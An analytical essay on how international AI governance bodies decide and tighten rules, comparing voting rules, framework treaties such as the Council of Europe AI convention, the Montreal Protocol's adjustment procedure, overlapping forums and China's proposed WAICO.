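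The remaining objection is that weights go out of date. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its votes at the IMF and the World Bank lagged far behind, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its frustration was widely seen as one reason it created the AIIB, where it has 26.4% of the votes. The AIIB's most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

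Changing the IMF's rules is slow because the members who would lose from a change can often block it. Its *Articles of Agreement* (2020) record that an amendment which the governors approved in December 2010 took effect only in January 2016, after a long wait for the US Congress. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, which would be far too infrequent for AI. If a country with 10% of the world's computing capacity doubled it every year while everyone else's grew by 50% a year, it would have 32% after five years, but its vote would still be based on 10%.

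An AI body could avoid this by recalculating votes every year from a formula in the treaty, so that nobody had to approve each change. Intelsat did this once its permanent treaty took effect in 1973. The leading powers would then have to accept in advance that they might lose their vetoes if they fell behind. A government that expected to stay ahead might agree to this, but one that feared decline would probably insist on a permanent veto, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did in 1945.

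## The case for framework treaties that tighten over time

Governments that cannot agree on who gets a veto over strict rules may still agree on a treaty with few strict rules. Advocates of framework conventions would start with such a treaty, bring it into force once a few states had ratified it, and add stricter duties later, often in protocols, which are separate agreements attached to the main treaty.

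The case for a framework treaty is mostly about timing. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) applies the "Collingridge dilemma" to AI. Governments don't know a new technology's effects well enough to write good rules, but by the time they do, the technology is much harder to change. With a framework treaty, governments can set up the meetings, reports and staff early and write the detailed rules as evidence comes in. General duties are also easier to get through a national parliament than limits on an industry. A wary government can join without knowing what later protocols will contain, because a protocol normally binds only the states that ratify it.

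Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues proposed such a treaty in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would agree on common goals for AI's benefits and its worldwide risks, and leave specific commitments to protocols. In the earlier example of a safety threshold, the convention might require every party to have advanced models tested and to share the results, while a protocol would set the score. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, has similarly argued that AI governance has to be "binding yet flexible".

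### How outsiders shaped a European treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is the first binding international treaty on the subject. According to the Council of Europe, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States took part in the drafting as observer states, as did the non-member states Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. The European Commission negotiated for the EU's members. China, India and Russia did not take part.

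Only the 46 members could vote, but Hoxtell, who interviewed participants, found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The United States had influence because it could refuse to sign, and the other governments wanted a treaty that reached beyond Europe. This supports the argument, from the debate on weighted votes, that a leading power may not need many votes if the others badly want it to join.

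The main dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them by default but let each state exempt them. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf, because Congress had not decided how to regulate other companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position, which largely prevailed.

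Article 3 of the treaty, as printed in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", but may choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. A state that did nothing about private AI would breach the treaty, so Hoxtell's description of this as an exemption for most private activity is slightly too strong. But a state could argue that voluntary guidance was an appropriate measure, and nobody has the power to overrule it.

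So far only three signatories have declared how they will cover private companies, according to the Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, on Overheid.nl. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so the EU's promise will change little for many companies before then.

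The EU side insisted on leaving national security out of the treaty. EU governments had just demanded the same exemption in the AI Act, so they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. American officials wanted national security included so that a government that used AI for repression could not join the treaty while excusing its conduct on security grounds. They gave way when it became clear that the EU and others would not. Under the final text, exempt activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. An advanced model would therefore fall largely outside the treaty until its developer released it, unless testing it could interfere with human rights.

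European governments could accept a weak text fairly easily, because the AI Act already bound them to a stricter one. Companies do not seem to have felt threatened either. Hoxtell notes that far fewer of their representatives attended the plenary meetings after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. Civil society organisations, which the governments had shut out of the drafting group, warned that the treaty would be little more than symbolic. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft covered companies less fully than public bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*.

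Some of the remaining duties are fairly concrete. People whose human rights can be significantly affected by an AI system must have access to enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain to an authority. Each party also needs an independent body to oversee compliance. Other duties are very light. For example, a party must "assess the need" for a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it does not have to ban any.

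### What the parties could do together

Once the treaty is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, help settle disputes amicably, hold public hearings and consider additions to the treaty. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference cannot fine a state, inspect a developer or change any party's duties.

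The convention is hard to amend for a treaty that is supposed to tighten over time. The Committee of Ministers, which represents all 46 members of the Council of Europe, has to approve an amendment, and then every party has to accept it. If all 21 signatories became parties and each had an independent 95% chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 34%. Protocols could avoid this problem. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and these could bind willing states without the others. "ASEAN minus X" works similarly, but it needs every member's permission to begin.

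The treaty is also less open than its supporters suggest. States that took part in the drafting can sign it. Any other country outside the Council of Europe, such as Brazil, India or China, needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party, so Ukraine or Norway alone could keep China out. This rule protects the treaty's human rights purpose but makes the treaty an unlikely basis for a worldwide limit on advanced AI.

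### One ratification out of five

The convention still lacks four of the five ratifications it needs. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU (on behalf of its 27 members) signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Uruguay that September. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. The signatories are the EU, counted as one, 15 members of the Council of Europe and five countries that are not members of the Council.

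The EU took 20 months to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention after signing it. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. In March 2026, Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three of those that must come from members.

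The convention was therefore not in force in December 2026. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories had ratified on 5 December, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

A low ratification requirement lets a treaty start without its most reluctant signatories. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, San Marino and the EU could together bring the convention into force, but it would then include none of the countries with the leading AI developers. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration, but reports the hope that other governments will follow a few early ones because they want a say in how the Conference of the Parties works. There is little sign of this so far, and in 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was still urging member and observer states to sign and ratify.

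Meanwhile, the Council of Europe has worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, to develop HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025. Any state can use the method, whether or not it has signed the treaty. A framework can therefore be of some use before it becomes law, although states could have organised this training without a treaty.

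### The African Union and the nine-year wait

The African Union's (AU) decision rule looks well suited to avoiding deadlock. Under Article 7 of its founding act, the Assembly of heads of state and government decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of the member states (37 of 55). Unlike in ASEAN, a few objectors cannot block a decision.

In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in Accra. The strategy, which runs from 2025 to 2030, encourages governments to write national AI policies, invest in data, computing power and skills, and manage the risks. It creates no legal duties, so no parliament had to approve it and governments could begin using it at once.

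The AU's treaty on cyber security and personal data, known as the Malabo Convention, took much longer. Heads of state adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Mauritania supplied the last of these in May 2023, and the treaty took effect that June, almost nine years after its adoption. One of its rules, which matters for AI, is that a decision with legal or other significant effects on a person may not rest solely on automated processing of data to evaluate them. When the rule took effect, it bound little more than a quarter of the AU's members, and these did not include Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt or South Africa.

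The AU's voting rule could not have prevented this, because it governs the adoption of a text, which each country must then ratify separately. The Malabo Convention made ratification harder by combining electronic commerce, data protection and cybercrime, which often belong to different ministries. Many countries also had no data protection law or authority at the time, so joining meant writing a law and paying for a new office. Governments lost very little by waiting, since the treaty brought no money or market access. For cybercrime, some governments preferred an older Council of Europe convention, which offered practical cooperation with police in Europe and North America.

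African governments can ratify quickly when they expect to gain. They signed the agreement on the African Continental Free Trade Area in March 2018, and it entered into force in May 2019, although it needed 22 ratifications, seven more than the Malabo Convention. Early members of a free trade area help write its tariff schedules, and countries that stay out risk losing trade. An AI treaty would probably be ratified faster if it offered comparable benefits, such as access to computing power or to the results of safety tests.

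### Three ways to tighten without ratifying again

A framework treaty could not keep up with AI if every stricter rule needed a new round of ratifications. Some treaties avoid this by having states agree, when they ratify, to a simpler procedure for certain changes. Suppose an AI treaty with 100 parties bars the release of any model that scores above 80 on a test of finding and exploiting holes in software. Researchers then discover that models become dangerous at 60.

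The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would handle this as an "adjustment". The secretariat would send the proposal to all parties at least six months before a meeting, where they would first try to reach consensus. If that failed, they could adopt the new score with two-thirds of the votes, as long as that majority included more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. The score of 60 would bind every party, including those that voted no, six months after formal notice of the decision.

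Until 1990, the second condition in the Montreal Protocol was that supporters account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, a kind of weighted voting. An AI treaty could replace the Protocol's two groups with countries that host leading developers and countries that do not. The choice of groups matters because if the United States and China were the only hosts, a majority of hosts would require both, giving each a veto.

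Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol can change the limits only for chemicals it already lists. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same adjustment procedure could use it to lower the maximum score allowed on a hacking test, but not to add a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Its drafters would be wise to list many dangerous abilities at the start, even if the limits for some of them are lenient.

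The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment explicitly, and none of the amendments from 1966 to 1973 took effect. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for technical rules. If the AI treaty used the same procedure, a two-thirds majority would adopt the score of 60, and states would then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The change would fail if more than a third of the parties objected, or if the objectors held at least half of the world's computing capacity (in shipping, half of the merchant tonnage). Otherwise it would take effect six months after the period ended for all parties except those that had objected.

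Few governments opt out of shipping rules, partly because foreign ports can inspect and detain their ships. AI developers may face no such pressure. Tacit acceptance also does not help if supporters cannot get a rule adopted. In October 2025, for example, IMO members under heavy American pressure voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year their decision on a plan to charge ships for emissions.

Under the 2023 treaty on marine life in the high seas, in force since January 2026, the parties must try to reach consensus before creating a protected area. If they fail, two-thirds of them can declare that they have exhausted all efforts to agree, and three-quarters can then adopt the decision. It binds the parties 120 days after the meeting. Before then, a party can object, but only for listed reasons, such as that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or that it cannot practicably comply.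 An objecting party must take measures of equivalent effect where it can and renew its objection every three years. If the same rules applied to the AI threshold, a government could not opt out simply because its company disliked the score, though it might well claim discrimination. The procedure is still new, so nobody knows how strictly the parties will judge objections.

In the table, all 100 parties vote on lowering the score, and every state that votes no also objects afterwards if it can. Five countries host leading developers. The United States has 60% of the world's computing capacity and China has 20%, as in the discussion of weighted votes.

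| Vote on the new score | Montreal adjustment | Tacit acceptance | High seas rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for, 30 against, including the United States and China | Binds everyone | Blocked by the United States | Fails |
| 80 for, 20 against, including the United States but no other host | Binds everyone | Blocked by the United States | Binds, with narrow grounds for objection |
| 80 for, 20 against, including China but no other host | Binds everyone | Binds everyone except the 20 | Binds, with narrow grounds for objection |

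The Montreal device gives the strictest results, which may deter the United States and China from signing a treaty that contains it. Tacit acceptance is the easiest of the three for a reluctant government to agree to, but also the slowest, because at least 18 months would pass between the vote and the new score taking effect. The high seas rule would take only about four months.

Agreeing in advance to later changes can also create domestic legal problems. In 2006 a US appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. The court worried about giving an international body the power to make domestic law. An American president who accepted an automatic AI threshold would probably need Congress to pass a law giving effect to future changes. None of the three devices helps get a treaty ratified in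 the first place, and the Council of Europe's convention has been stuck at that stage for more than two years.

### Whether thin treaties grow

The ozone treaties are the best evidence against critics who say that governments sign a weak treaty to avoid a strict one, and that it then stays weak. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the century. It could enter into force only with 11 ratifications from states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so it could not start with minor users alone. Using the protocol's adjustment procedure, the parties replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000 when they met in 1990, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward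 to 1996. Every UN member state eventually joined.

The UN climate convention of 1992 developed differently. Its first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, set binding emissions limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. An amendment with new limits for 2013 to 2020 needed 144 acceptances and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Climate diplomacy has produced regular reports, funds and some pressure on governments, but after more than thirty years the convention still has no binding limits comparable to those on ozone-depleting gases.

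Part of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties comes from the problems themselves. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases and could sell substitutes, whereas almost every economy burns fossil fuels. AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies can build the most advanced models, but a company that has to withhold its best model has no substitute to sell. A duty to test models and fix dangerous faults might follow the ozone pattern, since companies could comply and keep selling. A limit on model capabilities would be closer to the climate case, with the added problem of military rivalry.

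The treaties' voting rules also differed. The Montreal Protocol let its parties adopt binding adjustments by vote from the start, although they have normally reached consensus. The climate convention left its voting rule to the first meeting of the parties, which had to adopt it by consensus. Oil exporters including Saudi Arabia opposed majority voting, and the parties have never agreed on a rule for matters of substance, so they have worked by consensus since 1995.

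Political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a broader doubt in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, states cooperate more deeply if the most committed ones begin alone, with strict rules, and admit others over time than if everyone joins at the start. A treaty that starts broad includes reluctant governments, which can hold back later rules. If this is right, states that want a strict AI threshold should write it among themselves and use access to their markets or computing power to draw others in. That works poorly if the countries with the leading developers are reluctant, because the early members would have few advanced models to regulate.

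The Council of Europe's negotiators sought broad participation, but nearly all the large countries they hoped to attract have yet to ratify. The slow start could help by making majority voting easier to adopt. Like the climate convention, the AI convention leaves the rules of procedure to its parties, who must adopt them by consensus within a year of its entry into force. If the EU and a few small European states are the only parties at that point, they could probably agree to take decisions by majority, and governments that joined later would have to accept that rule or persuade the others to change it. The rule could cover recommendations and the format of national reports, but every party would still have to accept any amendment.

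## The case for many overlapping bodies instead of one

While the Council of Europe's convention waits for ratifications, governments are already dealing with AI through a dozen or more other bodies. On the fifth view, this is roughly how things should be. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with none above the others. Climate policy has long worked this way. Alongside the UN climate convention, the IPCC assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects in poorer countries, the Montreal Protocol covers some of the gases, and large cities have their own network and plans.

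Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick apply the idea to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the proposal. By December, a UN advisory body on AI was assuming that there would be several institutions. Klein and Patrick agree, because they think AI raises too many different problems, and involves too many kinds of actor and too much rivalry, for any one body to handle.

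### Why separate bodies might get further

A group of states that suits one task can be wrong for another. Officials who test whether a model can break into computer networks need secure laboratories and some trust in each other, so a small group will probably do this better than 193 governments. Training regulators in poorer countries requires those countries to take part. Klein and Patrick therefore divide the work into four functions (scientific understanding, common standards, wider access and collective security) and expect each to involve several institutions with different members.

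Work on the safety threshold could be divided too. Once scientists had settled on a test, regulators in the EU and other large markets could require developers to pass it, and a development bank could pay for the laboratories that poorer countries need to check the results. None of these steps needs a worldwide treaty. Klein and Patrick expect early progress to come from voluntary agreements and shared norms, which existing organisations can gradually build into their work.

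The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, reaches a similar conclusion after analysing 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. It recommends that governments cooperate on one domain at a time, and build on practical successes, before reaching a comprehensive agreement on principles.

Separate bodies can also try different rules. A single world body would have had to choose between the EU's computation threshold and ASEAN's reliance on companies' own risk assessments before anyone knew which worked better. But governments learn from an experiment only if someone measures the results, and ASEAN's guide requires no reporting.

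Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and fragmented governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms control bodies. They argued that a central organisation would have more political weight and would save states the expense of attending many forums, but that it could be slow and brittle, and that strict rules would be hard to combine with wide participation. They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be an improvement, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for now, and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies organised themselves or fell short.

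A final argument for overlapping bodies is that a deadlock in one need not stop the others. In 1996, a UN conference on conventional weapons, which decided by consensus, agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

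A little arithmetic shows how much extra forums can help. In the earlier worked example, 27 states that each accept a proposal with probability 0.95 reach unanimity 25% of the time. If four separate groups of that size considered the same proposal, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one adopted it would be

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

AI forums have many members in common, though. If the same reluctant governments sat in all four groups, the chance would stay close to 25%. Additional forums therefore help most when each can leave out the states that would object, but the rule then does not cover those states. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation seems to have accepted this narrower coverage for its leaders' declaration on AI. The text, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine member states but not India,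 the tenth.

### How the summits and the testing institutes decide

The AI summits are the loosest part of the regime complex. They have no charter and no permanent secretariat. The host government chooses the theme, circulates a draft and negotiates it with the other governments, and each then decides whether to sign. Nobody votes, so no state can stop the rest from signing.

At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI and commissioned a scientific report. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to define the level of risk at which they would not release a model. That level is similar to the safety threshold in the running example, except that each company would set its own.

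The next host, France, wanted to talk about investment and the public benefits of AI as well. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain also declined, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security. Supporters still got a statement without the country that has most of the leading developers, but it did little to restrain anyone. The change of theme was probably a greater loss. No permanent staff had the job of following up the Seoul promises, so the next host could decide whether those promises stayed on the agenda.

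An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network works by agreement among technical staff and cannot bind its members, each of which answers to its own government. It can, however, compare testing methods. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led joint tests of a model from Meta to find out how much small differences in procedure changed the results. A treaty that set a maximum test score would need this kind of work, because the limit would mean little if two laboratories measured the same model differently.

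The network has also survived a change of priorities. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and the British one replaced it with "security". An organisation whose treaty defined its purpose as safety might have found it harder to keep the United States as a member.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The largest recent addition to the regime complex is WAICO. The Chinese government proposed it on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang spoke at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to China's international state broadcaster (CGTN, 2026). Li also presented a thirteen-point action plan for global AI governance. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in the same city, with Guterres in the audience. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes WAICO as an independent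 intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News: Dominica, then Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 16 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, as well as Cuba, Belarus and Myanmar. Neither India nor any G7 country or EU member state had signed.

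By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first to ratify it. On 18 November, Vesti reported that the Russian government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. Chinese officials were still describing WAICO as an organisation in preparation, so the number of signatures shows support for the idea but not that the organisation is operating yet.

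SESEC explains that, under the WAICO agreement, a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may apply to join, and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. WAICO's three priorities are to offer training and joint research to countries with little AI capacity, to match those that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's role.

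The published summaries of WAICO's agreement leave out the clauses that matter most for comparing it with other organisations. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the agreement covers decision procedures, but CCTV, the foreign ministry and SESEC all omit the Council's voting rule, the members' budget contributions and the number of ratifications needed for entry into force. CCTV lists sovereign equality and consultation among the guiding principles, which suggests one vote per state and a preference for consensus. That is only a guess, because the UN Charter also affirms sovereign equality and still gives five states a veto. Funding may matter as much as votes, because if China pays for most of the training and computing power, other members will have good reason not to oppose it in the Council.

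CCTV assured potential members that joining WAICO would not affect their cooperation with others or put unnecessary limits on their own AI development. WAICO is therefore unlikely to set a binding safety threshold, but it could gain influence through technical standards. Six of its first 29 signatories belong to the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising standards, making different systems compatible and supporting open-source AI among WAICO's main functions. A country that builds its tax office or hospitals around one set of standards may find it expensive to change later, even if nobody required it to adopt them.

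In November, *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, justified the new organisation, WAICO, by pointing to the fragmentation of AI governance and the weak representation of developing countries. WAICO may well help with representation, but it adds to the fragmentation, at least until it absorbs or replaces some other bodies.

### A map of fifteen bodies

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its planned design with fourteen other AI bodies and texts. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They read each body's public documents, recorded who may join, and gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how strongly each text emphasises various principles (0, 0.5 or 1) and combined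 five of them in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The table gives some of their results. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all.

| Body or text | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
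| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Invited states | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

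Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership, no test of values and a focus on development. Western-led bodies concentrate on rights and safety and mostly admit states that share certain values. The UN bodies admit everyone but tie development to human rights. WAICO's focus on development also seems to meet a demand, since six of the seven non-Western bodies get full marks on a separate scale for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and none of the eight Western bodies does.

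The index is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. Three principles count positively and only two negatively, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1 rather than zero. A founding statement that promises everything will therefore appear to favour sovereignty and development. This bias doesn't fully explain WAICO's +2, because a body can score that high only if rights and safety together get no more than 1 out of 2. But the coding is based on the proposal, and the agreement that states signed in July also includes safe and ethical AI among its aims.

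The low score for structure is also out of date since the signing. WAICO now has a charter, named members, and a Council and Secretariat on paper, so the same method might give it three or four points. But its breadth score looks too high if one counts actual members, since its 38 signatories amount to about a fifth of the UN's membership and are fewer than the Council of Europe's member states.

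More generally, documents are good evidence of what governments were willing to put in writing, which words they avoided, and how their priorities changed, but poor evidence of what governments then do. Guey and colleagues cite an earlier review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely over what those principles meant. The missed deadlines under the EU's AI Act show that even a binding text is a poor guide to what governments will do. To find out what WAICO does for poorer countries, researchers will have to track how many people it trains, how much computing time it provides, and how many members switch to Chinese standards.

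### Forum shopping and rival blocs

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. In the 1980s, the United States and other rich countries were dissatisfied with the UN agency for intellectual property, where developing countries were numerous enough to resist stricter rules. They moved the subject into trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for them. The resulting agreement of 1994 bound every member of the new World Trade Organization.

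Defenders of overlapping bodies reply that the campaign against landmines also changed forums, and that Cihon and his co-authors say forum shopping is sometimes beneficial. Both points are fair, but some states can change forums more easily than others. Canada could host a negotiation, and the United States could offer access to its huge market. A small state can usually choose only among forums that others have set up. On AI, the United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel while it worked on testing with a small group of partners, and China supported the Panel while it built WAICO. Few of the other 191 UN members have similar options.

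Klein and Patrick worry that dissatisfied states will create new bodies to undermine the old ones, which they think is particularly common between strategic rivals like the United States and China. They see cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance badly split. WAICO's membership and the divided UN vote of November 2026 give this fear some support. Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as the beginning of a second pole in AI governance.

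The membership lists do not divide into two closed blocs, however. Kenya belongs both to WAICO and to the network of safety institutes. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members had signed up to WAICO by August, and they are as bound by ASEAN's own texts as before. For these governments, belonging to both sides is a way to get training or technology from each without choosing between them. This will stay easy only as long as nobody forces them to choose, for instance by making access to advanced chips depend on which standards a country uses.

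Klein and Patrick suggest inviting rivals into at least some bodies, and they praise Britain for inviting China to the Bletchley summit. WAICO could do this through its observer status. A safety institute from a non-member country might explain its tests there without its government accepting anything else.

### Poor states and empty chairs

Every additional forum takes up its members' time. Take a hypothetical government that follows eight AI bodies, each of which requires 30 working days a year, including preparation. The total is 240 days, slightly more than one official works in a year. A ministry with 60 AI specialists would spend less than 2% of its staff time on this. A ministry with three would spend more than a third, leaving it less time to regulate AI at home.

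Small ministries skip meetings, so the rules reflect the interests of those who attend. A single organisation would reduce this problem, but only if it replaced the other bodies. Poorer states can also share the work. The African Union could send one team of experts to a technical forum on behalf of several members, much as one EU delegate can speak for 27 governments, provided the members agree on what to say.

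Overlap also wastes experts' effort. The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and the annual report of the UN Panel both assess the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Some of this duplication is useful, because a finding is harder to dismiss when two groups reach it separately, and one report can continue if a government withdraws its support from the other. Sending two sets of questionnaires to the same ministries is harder to justify. The G7 and the OECD avoided this kind of duplication by splitting the work. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD, which already had the staff, has run the reporting on it since 2025.

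Such a division of labour is still the exception. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, Geith and co-authors surveyed more than a hundred AI institutions and found that they are concentrated in Europe and differ little in function. This counts against the claim that separate bodies specialise. Many have been doing similar work, while some tasks have no institution responsible for them.

### Tasks that no body takes on

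Military AI is the clearest gap. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention, the ASEAN guide and the UN Dialogue all leave it out. In each case, governments wanted to keep control of their armed forces; they did not leave it out because they assumed another forum would cover it. A fifth forum with the same members would therefore probably exclude it too. Governments have held separate summits on military AI since 2023, but these produce only voluntary texts.

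Limits on dangerous models are another gap, because for this kind of risk everyone gets roughly the protection of the laxest rule that applies to a capable developer. Suppose three groups of countries set the maximum score on a hacking test at 60, 70 and 90. A developer in the third group can release a model that scores 85, and criminals can use it against computers in the other two. Training regulators is different, since two bodies that each train a thousand produce two thousand in total, and it hardly matters if nobody coordinated the courses.

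Supporters of a regime complex can answer that a central body would not automatically close the gap, since it would also need consent from the countries where those developers are. They can also try to align the separate limits. If the groups recognised each other's test results, a developer would need to pass only once, and the stricter markets could refuse models from countries with laxer limits. Klein and Patrick propose that states negotiate shared principles early so that the various bodies complement each other. But principles would not be enough to align limits, because the United States, China and any other country with leading developers would have to agree on most of what a treaty would contain, including the same maximum score or scores close enough that developers gained nothing by moving a release abroad.

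## How much time consensus costs, and whether AI can wait

People who call consensus slow may mean the time governments take to agree on a text, to bring it into force, or to update it when circumstances change. An organisation's voting rule affects agreement and updates more than entry into force. The African Union can adopt texts by a two-thirds majority, but its cyber security treaty took nine years to get enough ratifications to enter into force.

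### Five AI texts compared

| Text and how governments decided | Agreeing on it | Taking effect | Changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (qualified majority, with Parliament) | April 2021 to May 2024: 37 months | In force August 2024; the last high-risk duties start in August 2028 | November 2025 to July 2026: 8 months |
| Council of Europe convention (negotiators sought broad agreement) | April 2022 to May 2024: 25 months | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force 27 months later | Every party must accept an amendment |
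| UN Panel and Dialogue (consensus, with a vote in reserve) | January to August 2025: 7 months | The Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026; the Dialogue met in July | Needs a new resolution; none so far |
| ASEAN guide (consensus) | February 2023 to February 2024: 12 months | At once, as voluntary advice | Ministers added an edition on generative AI after 11 months |
| WAICO (only willing states signed) | July 2025 to July 2026: just under 12 months | China and Russia approved the agreement in November 2026 | No published rule |

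The AI Act is the only text in the table that a majority could have imposed on unwilling states, yet it took the longest to agree. The ASEAN guide, which any of ten governments could have stopped, took a third as long. Voting rules therefore explain little of the difference in how long the five texts took to agree.

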